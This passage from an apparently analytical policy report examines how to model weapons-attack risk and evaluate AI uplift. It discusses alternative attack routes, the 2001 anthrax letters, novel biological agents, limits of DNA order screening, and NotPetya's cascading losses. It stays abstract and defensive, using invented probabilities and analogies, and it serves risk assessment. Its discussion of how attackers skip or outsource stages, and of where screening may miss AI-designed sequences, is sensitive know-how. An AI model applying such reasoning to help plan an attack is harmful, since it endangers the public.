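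In reply, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed to a footnote that defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, and Iraq, South Africa and Aum did not. She described Sverdlovsk as an accident involving an agent still under development. She also excluded the Rajneeshees, a religious group that deliberately spread salmonella in Oregon in 1984, because their attack was crude and local.

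This definition makes her claim clearer but narrower. Her evidence supports the view that mass-casualty weapons are hard to develop, but it has little bearing on attackers who would settle for less deadly weapons. South Africa's programme shows how much the definition matters. She counts it as a failure, but Hymans notes that it succeeded at its main assigned task, supplying weapons for assassinations.

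Integration is easier for small groups in some ways, because they have fewer people to coordinate and may not need industrial production or long storage. But they usually start with less expertise and cannot bring in the designers as Stepnogorsk did. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley acknowledged in the same exchange that Aum, with its money and stable surroundings, "operated more like a state than most terrorist groups". Aum's failure is therefore encouraging evidence about groups with the same aims and fewer resources, but it is weak evidence about groups with more modest aims.

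Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) agree with her that skill in handling organisms is a greater barrier than obtaining the materials. Like her, they rely on the record of past state programmes and terrorist plots, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. None of these cases can show what people with current AI models would achieve.

### What evidence would decide

A trial with harmless materials could measure integration directly. Some participants would do a series of tasks separately, with standard materials for each. Others would do the same tasks in sequence, using what they made in one task for the next. Half of each group would have an AI model. The table gives invented results.

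| Share who complete every task | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 30% | 40% |
| Linked tasks | 10% | 20% |

The completion rate for linked tasks is a third of the rate for separate tasks when people work without the model, and half when they work with it. In this example, the model therefore helps people join the tasks as well as complete them. If it had helped only with the separate tasks, about 13 per cent of its users would have completed the linked version.

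Researchers could also repeat the Stepnogorsk transfer with an ordinary, harmless procedure. One laboratory would receive only the written protocol, another the protocol and access to an AI model, and a third the protocol and a visit from its authors. If the laboratory with the AI model did nearly as well as the one that was visited, this would support Brent and McKelvey's position much more strongly than accurate answers in a dialogue do. If only the visit helped, the result would support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's. A real study would need many laboratories in each group and enough time for people to learn by practice.

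Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes that researchers observe scientists who use AI in their daily work and record what goes wrong and how the scientists fix it. This would show realistically how AI helps trained people, but not what a novice could do with it.

None of these studies would reproduce the secrecy and mistrust that she thinks ruined several programmes, because volunteers can order supplies openly and have no reason to hide their failures. Evidence about the effects of secrecy and mistrust has to come from real programmes and plots, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks is confidential.

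## Attacks that skip or replace stages

A stage list describes one route from first idea to use, but an attacker can take any route that works. The work of joining the listed stages can therefore stop only an attacker whose route includes them. Suppose a student has to mow a lawn, but the mower's engine will not start. An evaluator might list the stages as diagnosing the fault, buying the part, fitting it and cutting the grass. The student could instead borrow a neighbour's mower, pay a mechanic to do the repair, or use a hand mower.

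An attack can depart from the list in the same three ways. Someone else may already have completed a stage, the attacker may have another party carry out a stage, or the kind of weapon may not require a stage.

### How a stage drops out

Analysts of nuclear terrorism usually assume that someone else has already produced the nuclear material. Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* considers four ways terrorists might get a bomb or the material for one: theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, the black market, and provision by a state. All four skip production, which the Office of Technology Assessment considered the hardest stage for most countries, but terrorists face another obstacle instead because governments guard the weapons and material they have made.

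The attacker must also be able to use what someone else has made. According to an article published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, thieves will steal nuclear material wherever they think they have the best chance of meeting their objectives, which include being able to set off a bomb with it. Material that is easy to steal does not give them a workable route if they cannot use it.

An attacker who hands a stage to another party relies on that party's skill instead of their own, but the handoff can cause delays or failure. The Soviet institute that designed an anthrax weapon left its production to Stepnogorsk, which took years to make the design work. Outside a state programme, the other party may also refuse or go to the police. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2 chance of completing a stage alone and a specialist has a 0.8 chance, but there is only a 0.5 chance that the specialist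 will agree and keep quiet. Handing over the stage then raises the chance of completing it to 0.4 rather than 0.8.

The stages an attack needs depend on the weapon and its purpose. South Africa's biological programme supplied weapons for assassinations, which require smaller quantities than an army would need. Leaving out a stage can also reduce the harm an attack causes, as Shea and Gottron acknowledged when they shortened their diagrams for terrorist groups.

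### The arithmetic of two routes

The five-stage route in the earlier example had a 0.003 chance of success. Suppose the same attacker could take a three-stage route with a 0.2 chance of success at each stage. The chance of completing it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, which is more than twice as high, even though each stage is as hard as the hardest ones on the five-stage route. If the chance at each stage were 0.1 instead, the three-stage route would have only a 0.001 chance of success, lower than the five-stage route.

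Now suppose a safeguard halves the chance of success at one stage. The table shows how much the effect depends on where the safeguard applies. The last column assumes that the attacker tries both routes and that the attempts are independent.

| Safeguard | Five-stage route | Three-stage route | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Halves a stage found only on the five-stage route | 0.0015 | 0.008 | 0.0095 |
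| Halves a stage found only on the three-stage route | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Halves a stage that both routes need | 0.0015 | 0.004 | 0.0055 |

The safeguard on the five-stage route halves the chance of completing that route but lowers the chance that at least one attempt succeeds by only about 14 per cent. It has no effect on an attacker who would have chosen the three-stage route anyway.

The attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, because an attacker who lacks a skill that both routes require may fail at both. In that case, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 0.008 and 0.011. Trying both routes also divides the attacker's time and money. If this reduced the chance of success at every stage by a tenth, the combined chance would be about 0.0076, slightly lower than the chance of succeeding by the three-stage route alone with full effort.

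### The 2001 anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations in New York and two senators in Washington. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The Justice Department (2010) closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. He killed himself in July 2008, when officials were about to charge him, according to The Black Vault's *Amerithrax Investigation*, a page on a website that collects government records. No court therefore tested the case against him.

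If the Justice Department is right, the attacker was an insider whose employer had already completed much of the work on a stage list. The institute had trained him, given him a laboratory, and obtained dangerous organisms for legitimate research. The Postal Service then completed part of the delivery stage by carrying the letters, without knowing what was in them.

His job would have made production easier, but he would not have skipped it completely. The Justice Department identified a flask at the institute as the parent material of the spores in the letters. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the flask was not their immediate source. Even if the spores ultimately came from it, someone had to carry out further production. A stage list that marked production as "already done" for this attacker would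 therefore be wrong.

#### How far the science supports the attribution

At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the bureau's scientific methods and concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the news release that accompanied the review, explains that spores in the letters and in the flask shared several genetic features. This was consistent with the FBI's account, but investigators had not fully explored whether the same features could have arisen independently. The FBI had also collected samples from laboratories around the world for comparison, but its instructions for preparing them were not precise enough to ensure that every laboratory followed the same procedure, which weakened the comparison.

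Late in its work, the committee also learned of tests at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. The results were inconsistent, and the committee recommended a further review.

These findings do not show that the Justice Department accused the wrong man. The committee did not examine the rest of the criminal investigation, which included more than 10,000 interviews, and it offered no view on anyone's guilt. The Justice Department responded to the review with an FBI statement that the new field of microbial forensics "proved significant in solving this case". The committee's findings and the FBI's statement can both be true, because evidence that cannot identify a source by itself can still help investigators decide where to look.

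#### What the case can show about stages

The review also shows how hard it is to estimate a stage's probability, even after a successful attack and some 600,000 hours of investigators' work. The National Research Council found no scientific basis for an accurate estimate of the time or skill needed to prepare the material, and its range for the time ran from days to months. The case therefore gives analysts very little evidence of how hard production is.

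Whether the attacker completed weaponization depends on the definition. If the term means making something fit for delivery, any deliberate mailing of spores would qualify. The National Research Council noted that the term more often refers to material improved to spread more easily, and it found no evidence that anyone had deliberately added anything for that purpose. Analysts who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether the attack skipped a stage.

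An insider also has both a shorter route and unusual expertise, so the letters cannot show what an unskilled person could do with the same route. *Who Should We Fear More* found that weak attackers benefit most when the number of steps falls, but this assumes the shorter route is open to them. An insider's route is open only to people with access, who are few and mostly skilled.

The letters prove that an attack can begin with much of the work already done, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports discussions with scientists from more than 30 Swiss institutes, who mentioned the letters as the only large-scale misuse of research so far. Most considered the risk of such misuse very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats.

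### What a test built around one route can miss

An AI evaluation designed around the longest route can measure uplift that would not help the attacker. Suppose a model doubles the chance of success at one stage of the five-stage route, raising the route's total chance from 0.003 to 0.006. An attacker who already planned to take the three-stage route gains nothing, because that route has a 0.008 chance of success. If the model instead tripled the chance at the same stage, the five-stage route would become the better one, at 0.009. The evaluator would report that the model had tripled the chance of a successful attack, but this attacker's chance would have risen by only an eighth.

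The same evaluation can also miss a model's help in choosing a route. If an attacker knows only the five-stage route and learns of the shorter one from a model, the chance of success rises from 0.003 to 0.008 without any stage becoming easier. The model doesn't have to invent the shorter route, which may be well known to specialists. A model could also reduce the chance of success by recommending the longer route to someone who would otherwise have taken the shorter one.

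Most of the trials described earlier could not detect either effect. Amazon's researchers chose the weapon, agent and target for their participants, and OpenAI set a separate task for each stage. The UK AI Security Institute's network test starts every AI agent from the same point of entry. These choices make it easier for graders to compare results, but the results then apply only to the chosen route.

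*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that many biological evaluations measure help to novices rather than experts. An insider needs much less basic instruction than a novice, and may gain nothing from it at stages the employer has already completed. Results from a trial with novices are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would help an insider with the remaining stages.

Researchers could measure how much an AI model helps people choose a route by setting a harmless goal and letting participants decide how to reach it. In a hypothetical trial, students are asked to mow a lawn, but the engine of their mower is broken. Of 100 students without a model, 30 mow the lawn, compared with 45 of 100 students with one. In each group, 20 students succeed by repairing the engine, and the other successful students borrow a mower or find another solution. A test of engine repair alone would show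 no uplift, even though the success rate for mowing the lawn was 15 percentage points higher with the model.

Testing the longest route still makes sense if it leads to much greater harm. Suppose a successful attack would cause 100 units of harm by the three-stage route and 1,000 by the five-stage route. The expected harm is then 0.8 units and 3 units respectively, so the five-stage route contributes more to the total even though it is less likely to succeed. The anthrax letters killed five people, far fewer than would die in the attacks that developers' thresholds are meant for. An evaluator concerned with mass casualties may be right to concentrate on a longer route if no shorter one leads to the same harm.

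### Several chains and shared stages

Stage lists are still useful when other routes exist, because analysts can map more than one route. The IAEA maps every plausible path to nuclear material, and an event tree branches at each choice. Batalis uses two routes, one for deliberate misuse and one for a laboratory accident, and marks which safeguards apply to both.

If the routes differ at only one stage, the analyst can keep a single chain and calculate that stage's probability from the alternatives. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does this for two of the six stages in its biological model, as it does for network access in its cyber model. If an attacker can try several independent ways of completing a stage, the chance that at least one works is

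p(stage) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances for the separate ways. With three ways that each have a 0.2 chance, the result is 0.488. An analyst who entered 0.2 for the stage would make the whole attack look less than half as likely as it is. But the formula gives too high a figure for an attacker who can afford only one attempt, whose chance is still 0.2, or whose attempts would all fail for the same reason.

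One route can also lead to another. A password stolen in one crime may let another criminal start a ransomware attack. For this reason, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends that future cyber models use an attack tree. The analyst would multiply the probability of each final outcome by its harm and add the results. This would also account for routes that lead to attacks of different sizes.

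Drawing several routes shows which stages they share, and those stages remain good places for safeguards. In the table of two routes, the safeguard on a shared stage halved the combined chance of success, a much larger effect than the same safeguard had on an unshared stage. Batalis recommends early detection of disease outbreaks, which is similarly useful because it can limit harm however the attacker obtained the agent.

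Michael Levi's argument about nuclear terrorism also depends on shared stages. After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA said it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. According to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Levi replied that terrorists planning a nuclear attack must also succeed at every stage, since defenders need to stop only one. He concluded that several imperfect defences could work well together, according to an Arms Control Association review of his book.

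This is correct for any single route, but if two routes have no stage in common, defenders must stop the attacker on both. Levi's case is stronger for nuclear terrorism because however the attacker obtains a weapon or material, they must still move it and set it off. Even defenses at a shared stage may not stop everyone. For example, checks on buyers of dangerous materials do not affect an insider whose employer already has the materials.

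### What additional routes cost

Each route an analyst adds requires more estimates, and the number of routes can grow quickly. Three options at each of five stages give 243 possible routes, and adding a fourth option at each stage raises the total to 1,024.

The Department of Homeland Security's event tree needed at least 5,448 probabilities for each of 28 agents, or about 150,000 in all if none were shared. Even a tree this large excluded attacks that used more than one agent, according to the National Academies.

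Five members of the review committee criticized this complexity in a separate commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They objected to the large number of events in each tree and wrote that the accompanying disease models needed data that did not exist, which gave the results an illusion of precision. In *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt the recommendations it considered credible and substantiated.

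Parnell and colleagues also argued that this method would have made the risk of the 11 September 2001 attacks look insignificant, because experts would have given small probabilities to the choices of target and weapon, which would then have been multiplied. This objection is only partly right, because any precisely described scenario has a small probability, and a good analyst adds up all the scenarios before judging the total. The more serious error, which the committee stressed, is treating the attacker's choices as a matter of chance.

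More data would help with some of these estimates, but others depend on judgement. Downes and Hobbs (2017) write in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* that the risk of nuclear terrorism is hard to assess, partly because the possible pathways are varied and there is no detailed historical record. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* leaves open whether the two stages in its biological model have enough substitutes to justify the formula, and suggests that the answer may depend on the attacker's skill.

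Secrecy makes the analyst's choices harder to check. The Department of Homeland Security classified its assessment as secret and declassified only parts of it for the published review. There are good reasons to withhold a complete list of routes, because it could help an attacker, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the analysts have missed a route.

Overlooking one route can matter more than errors in all the others. In the two-route example, the estimated combined chance of success is 0.0110. If the analyst has overlooked three routes that each have a 0.0001 chance, the true figure is 0.0113. If the analyst has overlooked a single route with a 0.05 chance, the true figure is about 0.06, more than five times the estimate, and better data on the two known routes would not reveal the mistake.

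## Novel agents and cascading harm

Every route described so far starts with a known weapon and ends when the attacker uses it. An attacker might instead design a novel agent, one that is new or so heavily altered that it appears on no existing list of threats. The harm from a completed attack also depends on what happens after delivery, and can range from very little to a great deal.

### Design as a loop

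Doctors and scientists have already recorded what known agents do, so an attacker who picks one can skip most of the testing that a novel agent would need. Choosing a novel agent therefore adds work to the attack chain.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, as a four-step cycle. Researchers design something, build it, test it and learn from the results, then start again with a better design.

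A chain model represents iterative design poorly because it treats failure at any stage as the end of the attempt. In a design loop, most tests fail and the failures are useful. The chance of success depends on how many rounds the designer can carry out. If the rounds are independent, the calculation is the same as for a stage that can be completed in several ways.

Suppose a team is inventing a new lawnmower engine. Each round takes six months, one for design and five for building and testing, and has a 5 per cent chance of producing a working engine. The table shows the team's chance of success within five years and how three kinds of help would change it.

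| Help | Rounds in five years | Chance per round | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| Software makes design almost instant | 12 | 5% | 46% |
| Software makes each design twice as likely to work | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| Building and testing take two months instead of five | 20 | 5% | 64% |

Making design faster barely helps because the team spends most of its time in the workshop. An evaluator who measured only how quickly the software produces designs would greatly overstate its effect. Real rounds may not be independent, though. Later rounds are more likely to succeed if the team learns from its failures, but every round will fail if its basic idea is wrong.

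Past success rates are a poor guide to work on novel agents. The programmes and plots that analysts draw on mostly involved known agents, and GovAI's estimate of laboratory success is explicitly for making a known virus. Such a rate could be too high for a novel agent, which needs more testing, or too low, because the rate predates current design tools. Ordinary biotechnology might provide better figures for each round, but its researchers work openly, with colleagues and suppliers who want to help.

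A new design may also be no better than an old one. In a well-known demonstration, an AI drug-discovery tool generated designs for toxic chemicals. Lalitha Sundaram of the University of Cambridge notes that people dispute the demonstration's practical importance, since many toxins are already known and the tool did not account for whether its designs would be stable. Counting novel designs therefore does not measure how much an attacker gains.

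### The 2018 framework

In 2018, a committee convened at the request of the US Department of Defense published a method for judging new biological capabilities without assuming a list of agents. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) rates each capability on four factors:

- usability of the technology, or how far the science has advanced and how easily people can use it
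- usability as a weapon, or whether the capability could produce something effective
- requirements of actors, meaning the skills and resources an attacker would need
- potential for mitigation, meaning what others could do to prevent an attack or limit its effects

The committee analysed each capability on these factors, then ranked it against the others. It gave its ratings in words and did not multiply them, so the method resembles a stage list more than a chain model. But it includes the attacker and the response, which many stage lists leave out.

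The committee placed the creation of new pathogens in the second-lowest of its five levels of concern, because both design and construction posed major challenges. Capabilities that started from known organisms mostly ranked higher. But one capability reached the highest level because it was so novel that existing countermeasures might not work against it. Novelty can therefore make an attack less likely to succeed but more harmful if it does.

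The committee could also rate a capability low for reasons unrelated to laboratory difficulty. It gave its lowest rating to human gene drives, which spread a genetic trait through a population by inheritance. It considered them impractical as weapons because the trait would take generations to spread.

The ranking is only relative, a weakness it shares with the Department of Homeland Security's scaled results. The committee called its assessment a snapshot and listed the bottlenecks for each capability, along with the scientific developments that might remove them. That list is more useful than the ranking for anyone updating the assessment, because it shows which judgement to revisit when the science changes.

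The committee also concluded that controls based on lists of dangerous agents would not be enough. A list can help a supplier recognize a known threat, but by definition it does not include novel agents. The committee still saw value in controlling access to physical materials, though it did not expect this to stop every kind of attack.

### What design tools could do in 2025

The 2025 report applied this approach to AI models trained on biological data. Its committee considered three tasks of increasing difficulty.

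| Task | Judgement in 2025 | Likely scale or main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Designing simple biological molecules, such as toxins | Tools could already do this | Harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more harmful | Tools might predict some specific features | Too little data, and complex interactions that are hard to model |
| Designing a virus from scratch | No available tool could do this | No suitable training data known to exist |

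The tools were therefore most capable where the potential harm was smallest. The committee found that AI helped most with ideas and designs, and could also help researchers interpret their results. It also found that AI did not necessarily make the designs easier to build, and that experiments were still needed. The committee expected automated laboratories to make building and testing easier in future.

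To keep its judgements current, the committee recommended an "if-then" strategy. Governments would watch for particular datasets and, if one appeared, check whether AI models had gained the ability it might enable. If a model had, they would assess the risk and look for signs of misuse. The reasoning is that a design tool needs good data, so the data should appear before the capability.

This could give an earlier warning than a developer's capability threshold, which applies only once a model exists. But it depends on knowing which data matter. Governments could miss a private dataset, and a model might combine several datasets that each look harmless. The committee's statement that no suitable data were known to exist has the same limitation.

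### Evidence from 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a continuing dispute about how capable the tools are. Proponents expect AI to speed up biology, while others play down its current abilities. The overview states that a design may not be viable, and that someone has to make and test it to learn whether it has practical value. RAND's 2026 tests of AI agents also suggested limits, since most agents could not use design tools consistently even on simple tasks.

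The 2025 judgements about particular tools may no longer hold. Software can improve much faster than laboratory work, so the finding that no tool could design a virus is likely to become outdated sooner than the finding that designs need testing. Automation could eventually weaken the second finding too. The Congressional Research Service reports that autonomous laboratories can already run experiments with little or no human participation, though this does not show that an attacker could use one to test designs.

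Two White House policies from 2026 focus on the step from computer design to laboratory work. One restricts certain high-risk research that would create or modify an organism, including work based on a computer-generated design. It prohibits purely computational research only if an entity of concern, such as a country of concern, takes part. The other requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check the customer and the order. These duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

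Screening sequence orders is a sensible safeguard if physical production remains the bottleneck. But checking an order for a novel sequence takes more than comparing it with a list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has warned that current screening tools might not detect some AI-designed sequences. Checks on customers would still help, because they do not depend on recognizing the sequence.

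### Does novelty distract from likelier attacks?

Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that hypothetical AI-designed weapons draw attention away from weapons that states already have or use. They cite Russia's use of a chemical agent in Ukraine and the Chinese military's rethinking of biological warfare as neglected threats. Arnold and Mauroni have both worked on US chemical and biological weapons policy for many years.

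They see a pattern that goes back at least to the attacks of 11 September 2001. People from neighbouring fields propose alarming scenarios, which gain influence because secrecy and a shortage of real incidents make almost any scenario seem possible. Specialists could challenge these scenarios, but the US government has closed or shrunk many of the offices and forums where they worked. The military's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for 20 years, so it has to cover more threats if each new scenario is added to the list.

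Arnold and Mauroni accept that concerns about AI and biology may be valid. They object to shifting attention from existing threats to these concerns before anyone has produced a threat assessment or decision framework that goes beyond proof of concept. They want policymakers to rely more on historical data, and suggest that AI companies help fund this data. A University of Maryland database of attempts by non-state groups to use CBRN weapons lost its US government funding in 2024.

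Their argument is strongest as a claim about priorities. It does not show that the risk from novel agents is small, and neither can a database of past incidents, because it contains few or no such attacks. The 2018 framework partly supports their position, since the committee used it to consider new pathogens and found them less concerning than several threats based on known organisms.

The usual reply is that a rare but severe attack can contribute more to expected harm than a common, minor one. Sandbrink expected design tools to enable the creation of pathogens much worse than any known today. He did not calculate expected harm, but an invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose a simple attack has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year and would kill five people, an average of 0.5 deaths a year. An attack with a novel agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year and would kill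 a million people, an average of 10 deaths a year. The novel agent contributes 20 times as much expected harm, even though the simple attack is 10,000 times as likely.

The answer depends on a probability that nobody has measured. If the chance of the severe attack were 1 in 10 million, it would cause an average of only 0.1 deaths a year, and the simple attack would matter more. Experts cannot reliably tell two such small probabilities apart. Sandbrink also expected design tools to help mainly states and well-resourced groups, and Cross and Carus argue that most governments have seen little military value in biological weapons.

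Even if the severe attack accounts for most of the expected harm, extra money may prevent more deaths if spent elsewhere. Suppose the same sum could either halve the risk of the simple attack or reduce the risk of the severe one by 1 per cent. In the original example, the first option would prevent an average of 0.25 deaths a year, compared with 0.1 for the second. A good case for preparing against novel agents therefore needs some evidence that the preparation would work.

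Some measures help against both kinds of attack. The National Academies recommended defences that cover many threats, and suggested improving public health surveillance to recognize unusual patterns of disease, which would also help in natural outbreaks. Arnold and Mauroni are wary of this overlap because they think the vague term "biothreat" has let officials spend defence money on natural disease. The disagreement is partly about whose budget should pay for measures that serve both purposes.

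### What happens after delivery

Many stage lists end with delivery because the attacker's work ends there. How much harm follows depends on how far the damage spreads, how people respond and which other systems rely on what the attack damaged.

Some harms keep spreading only if transmission stays above a threshold. Suppose an infectious disease starts with 100 cases and each case infects an average of 1.2 other people. After ten rounds of infection there will have been about 3,200 cases, and the number will still be rising. If the attacker completes the same stages but the public response reduces transmission by a third, each case infects an average of 0.8 people, and the outbreak dies out after a total of about 500 cases.

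The threshold does not apply to every weapon. Chemical agents do not spread from person to person as infections do, so Sandbrink expected AI to raise the maximum harm from chemical weapons less than from biological ones. But any attack can harm people it never reached directly by closing a port, filling a hospital or stopping a factory. A cascading failure occurs when damage to one thing causes failures in others that depend on it.

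### NotPetya

The best-documented example of damage spreading far beyond an attack's target is NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes how it entered through accounting software that Ukrainian firms widely used for tax reporting. NotPetya resembled ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but its makers had not designed it to keep track of the codes needed to unlock the files.

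The malware spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018), it reached about 200,000 computers worldwide. A software update that fixed one of the weaknesses was already available, but a company that had updated most of its computers was still vulnerable, because the malware could enter through one without the update, collect passwords there and use them to reach the others.

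Crosignani and colleagues compiled the losses that eight companies reported. The table shows these losses beside a separate list that the digital magazine service Zinio carried.

| Company | Crosignani and colleagues | Zinio | Some of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | $870 million | Stopped making some products and could not fill some vaccine orders |
| FedEx | $400 million | $400 million | European subsidiary still did some work by hand six weeks later |
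| Maersk | $300 million | $300 million | Reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days |
| Mondelez | $180 million | $188 million | Disrupted deliveries worldwide |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | $129 million | Halted production and shipping at several sites |
| Nuance | $92 million | Not listed | Interrupted transcription services for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Not listed | Lost email at various sites for days |
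| WPP | $15 million | Not listed | Limited damage because its systems were not fully connected |

The losses in the second column add up to about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the companies' customers, who were not necessarily infected themselves, lost another $7.3 billion, four times as much. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a summary by the same economists, explains that they compared these customers with similar firms that did not buy from the infected companies. After the attack, the customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the other firms.

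The economists found that losses were concentrated among the infected companies' customers that had few alternative suppliers. They found no significant effect on the infected companies' suppliers or on the customers' own customers. Many affected firms kept up investment and employment by borrowing from banks. The economists warn that the outcome could have been much worse if NotPetya had disabled the banks too.

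Luck also affected the outcome. Maersk had no usable backup of the servers that controlled access to its network, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*. It restored them from a single undamaged server in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected just before the malware arrived. If the power had stayed on, the same attack might have caused Maersk far larger losses.

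#### How firm the figures are

The most common estimate of the total damage is $10 billion, which the Zinio list attributes to the White House. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports the security company ESET's estimate that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. Together, these figures would put $2 billion of the damage outside Ukraine. The eight companies' reported losses account for almost all of that, so it cannot also include the customers' $7.3 billion. The estimates must therefore cover different kinds of loss, and analysts should not combine them.

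Even one study's estimate can change substantially. Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reported the $15 billion figure from the first version of the economists' paper. The revised version a year later gave $7.3 billion, which the economists call conservative. The evidence that losses spread to customers is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total. If estimates of a past attack's losses can differ by a factor of two, forecasts of an attack's consequences should have much wider ranges.

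### From a chain to a network

A network model represents many things that can fail and the links through which one failure can cause another. It differs from a chain model in three ways that matter for estimating harm.

Networks have branches, so one failure can cause several others at once. They can also have feedback, where a later failure makes an earlier one worse. A power cut might stop a town's water pumps, and the lack of water might then delay the power station's restart. Networks can have thresholds too. Suppose the town's hospital has enough fuel to run its generator for 48 hours. If half of power cuts last 10 hours and half last 60, the average is 35 hours. An analyst who used the average would predict that the hospital always stays open, but it would run out of fuel in half of all power cuts.

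Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, built a model of 50 global risks, from financial crises to pandemics. They took the likelihoods and the 515 links between risks from a survey of more than 1,000 experts, and fitted the model to a monthly record of events from 2000 to 2012. They compare it to house fires in a city, where some houses catch fire by themselves and others catch fire from their neighbours. The chance that an inactive risk starts in a given month is

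p(start) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃) …

where a is the chance that it starts by itself and each b is the chance that one of the active risks linked to it sets it off. If a is 1 per cent and three linked risks are active, each with a 2 per cent chance of setting it off, the total is 6.8 per cent. When the three are inactive, it falls back to 1 per cent. A chain model with a fixed probability for each event would miss this change.

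The version with links fitted the historical record significantly better than a version in which every risk was independent. In simulations, an average of 13.8 risks were active at a time with links and 10.8 without them. But Szymanski and colleagues compared the models on the same record they had used to fit them, so the comparison does not test prediction. Some results also look more like products of the fixed probabilities than forecasts. For example, a cascade that started with a water crisis had more than a 1 per cent chance of lasting over 800 years.

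The experts' assessments implied that cyberattacks were fairly likely but would seldom set off other global risks. NotPetya, four years after the survey, only partly contradicts this. It spread to many companies and their customers but caused nothing on the scale of a global financial crisis. An attack on a different target might have had a different result. MBA NewsLink's *New York Fed Warns of Financial System ‘Pre-Mortem’ Cyber Risk* reports another model's estimate that disabling any one of the five most active US banks would affect 38 per cent of the payments network on average.

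NotPetya also shows a weakness in the 50-risk model, which assumes that if one risk can set off another, the second can also set off the first. The NotPetya losses spread from companies to their customers but not measurably to their suppliers. An analyst who drew every link in both directions would have predicted supplier losses that the economists did not find.

AI risk studies often assume that weapons attacks and cyberattacks unfold as a chain of steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies both as linear, with direct effects that fall mainly on those involved. It reserves the non-linear label for risks such as a gradual loss of human control over AI. Yet its list of consequences for a cyberattack includes supply-chain disruption and international conflict, which extend well beyond the people first attacked. The linear label therefore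 fits the attacker's preparations better than the resulting harm.

### Adding a consequence stage

An analyst can add a consequence stage after delivery, as GovAI does with its parameters for the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. This partly corrects the omission, because attacks with very different effects no longer count equally. But a single average for harm can hide most of the important information, as these invented figures show.

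| Outcome after delivery | Chance | Harm | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly contained | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| Spreads before the response works | 9% | 1,000 | 90 |
| Overwhelms the response | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The average harm is 10,180, which is far from any of the three outcomes. About 98 per cent of it comes from an outcome with a 1 per cent chance. If that chance were actually 0.1 per cent, the average would be about 1,200. Someone who saw only the average could not tell how much it depends on that one estimate.

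The average also doesn't show how the harm could be reduced. If a better response halved the chance of the worst outcome, the average would fall by almost half, about as much as if defenders had halved the attacker's chance of success. AI could improve the response, since the National Academies expected it to improve disease surveillance and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. An analyst who updates the earlier stages but leaves the consequence figure fixed would count AI's help to attackers but not to defenders.

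Multiplying by an average harm is also a problem when the harm depends on how the attacker completes the earlier stages. A novel agent might be harder to make but also harder to treat. The average harm from known agents would then understate the damage from a successful attack with a novel one. As with groups of attackers, the analyst should calculate the total separately for each type of agent and then add the results.

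A consequence stage is therefore more useful as a set of branches than as one number. The analyst can report the chance of each outcome and the expected total, and use a network model to estimate the branches where enough data exist. For NotPetya, such a model would have to include the customers' alternative suppliers and access to credit. Many affected customers found new suppliers after the attack, and *Pirates without Borders* (2023), the journal version of the economists' study, adds that the new suppliers had stronger cybersecurity. Those customers could not have learned from an average loss per attack that finding another supplier could protect them.
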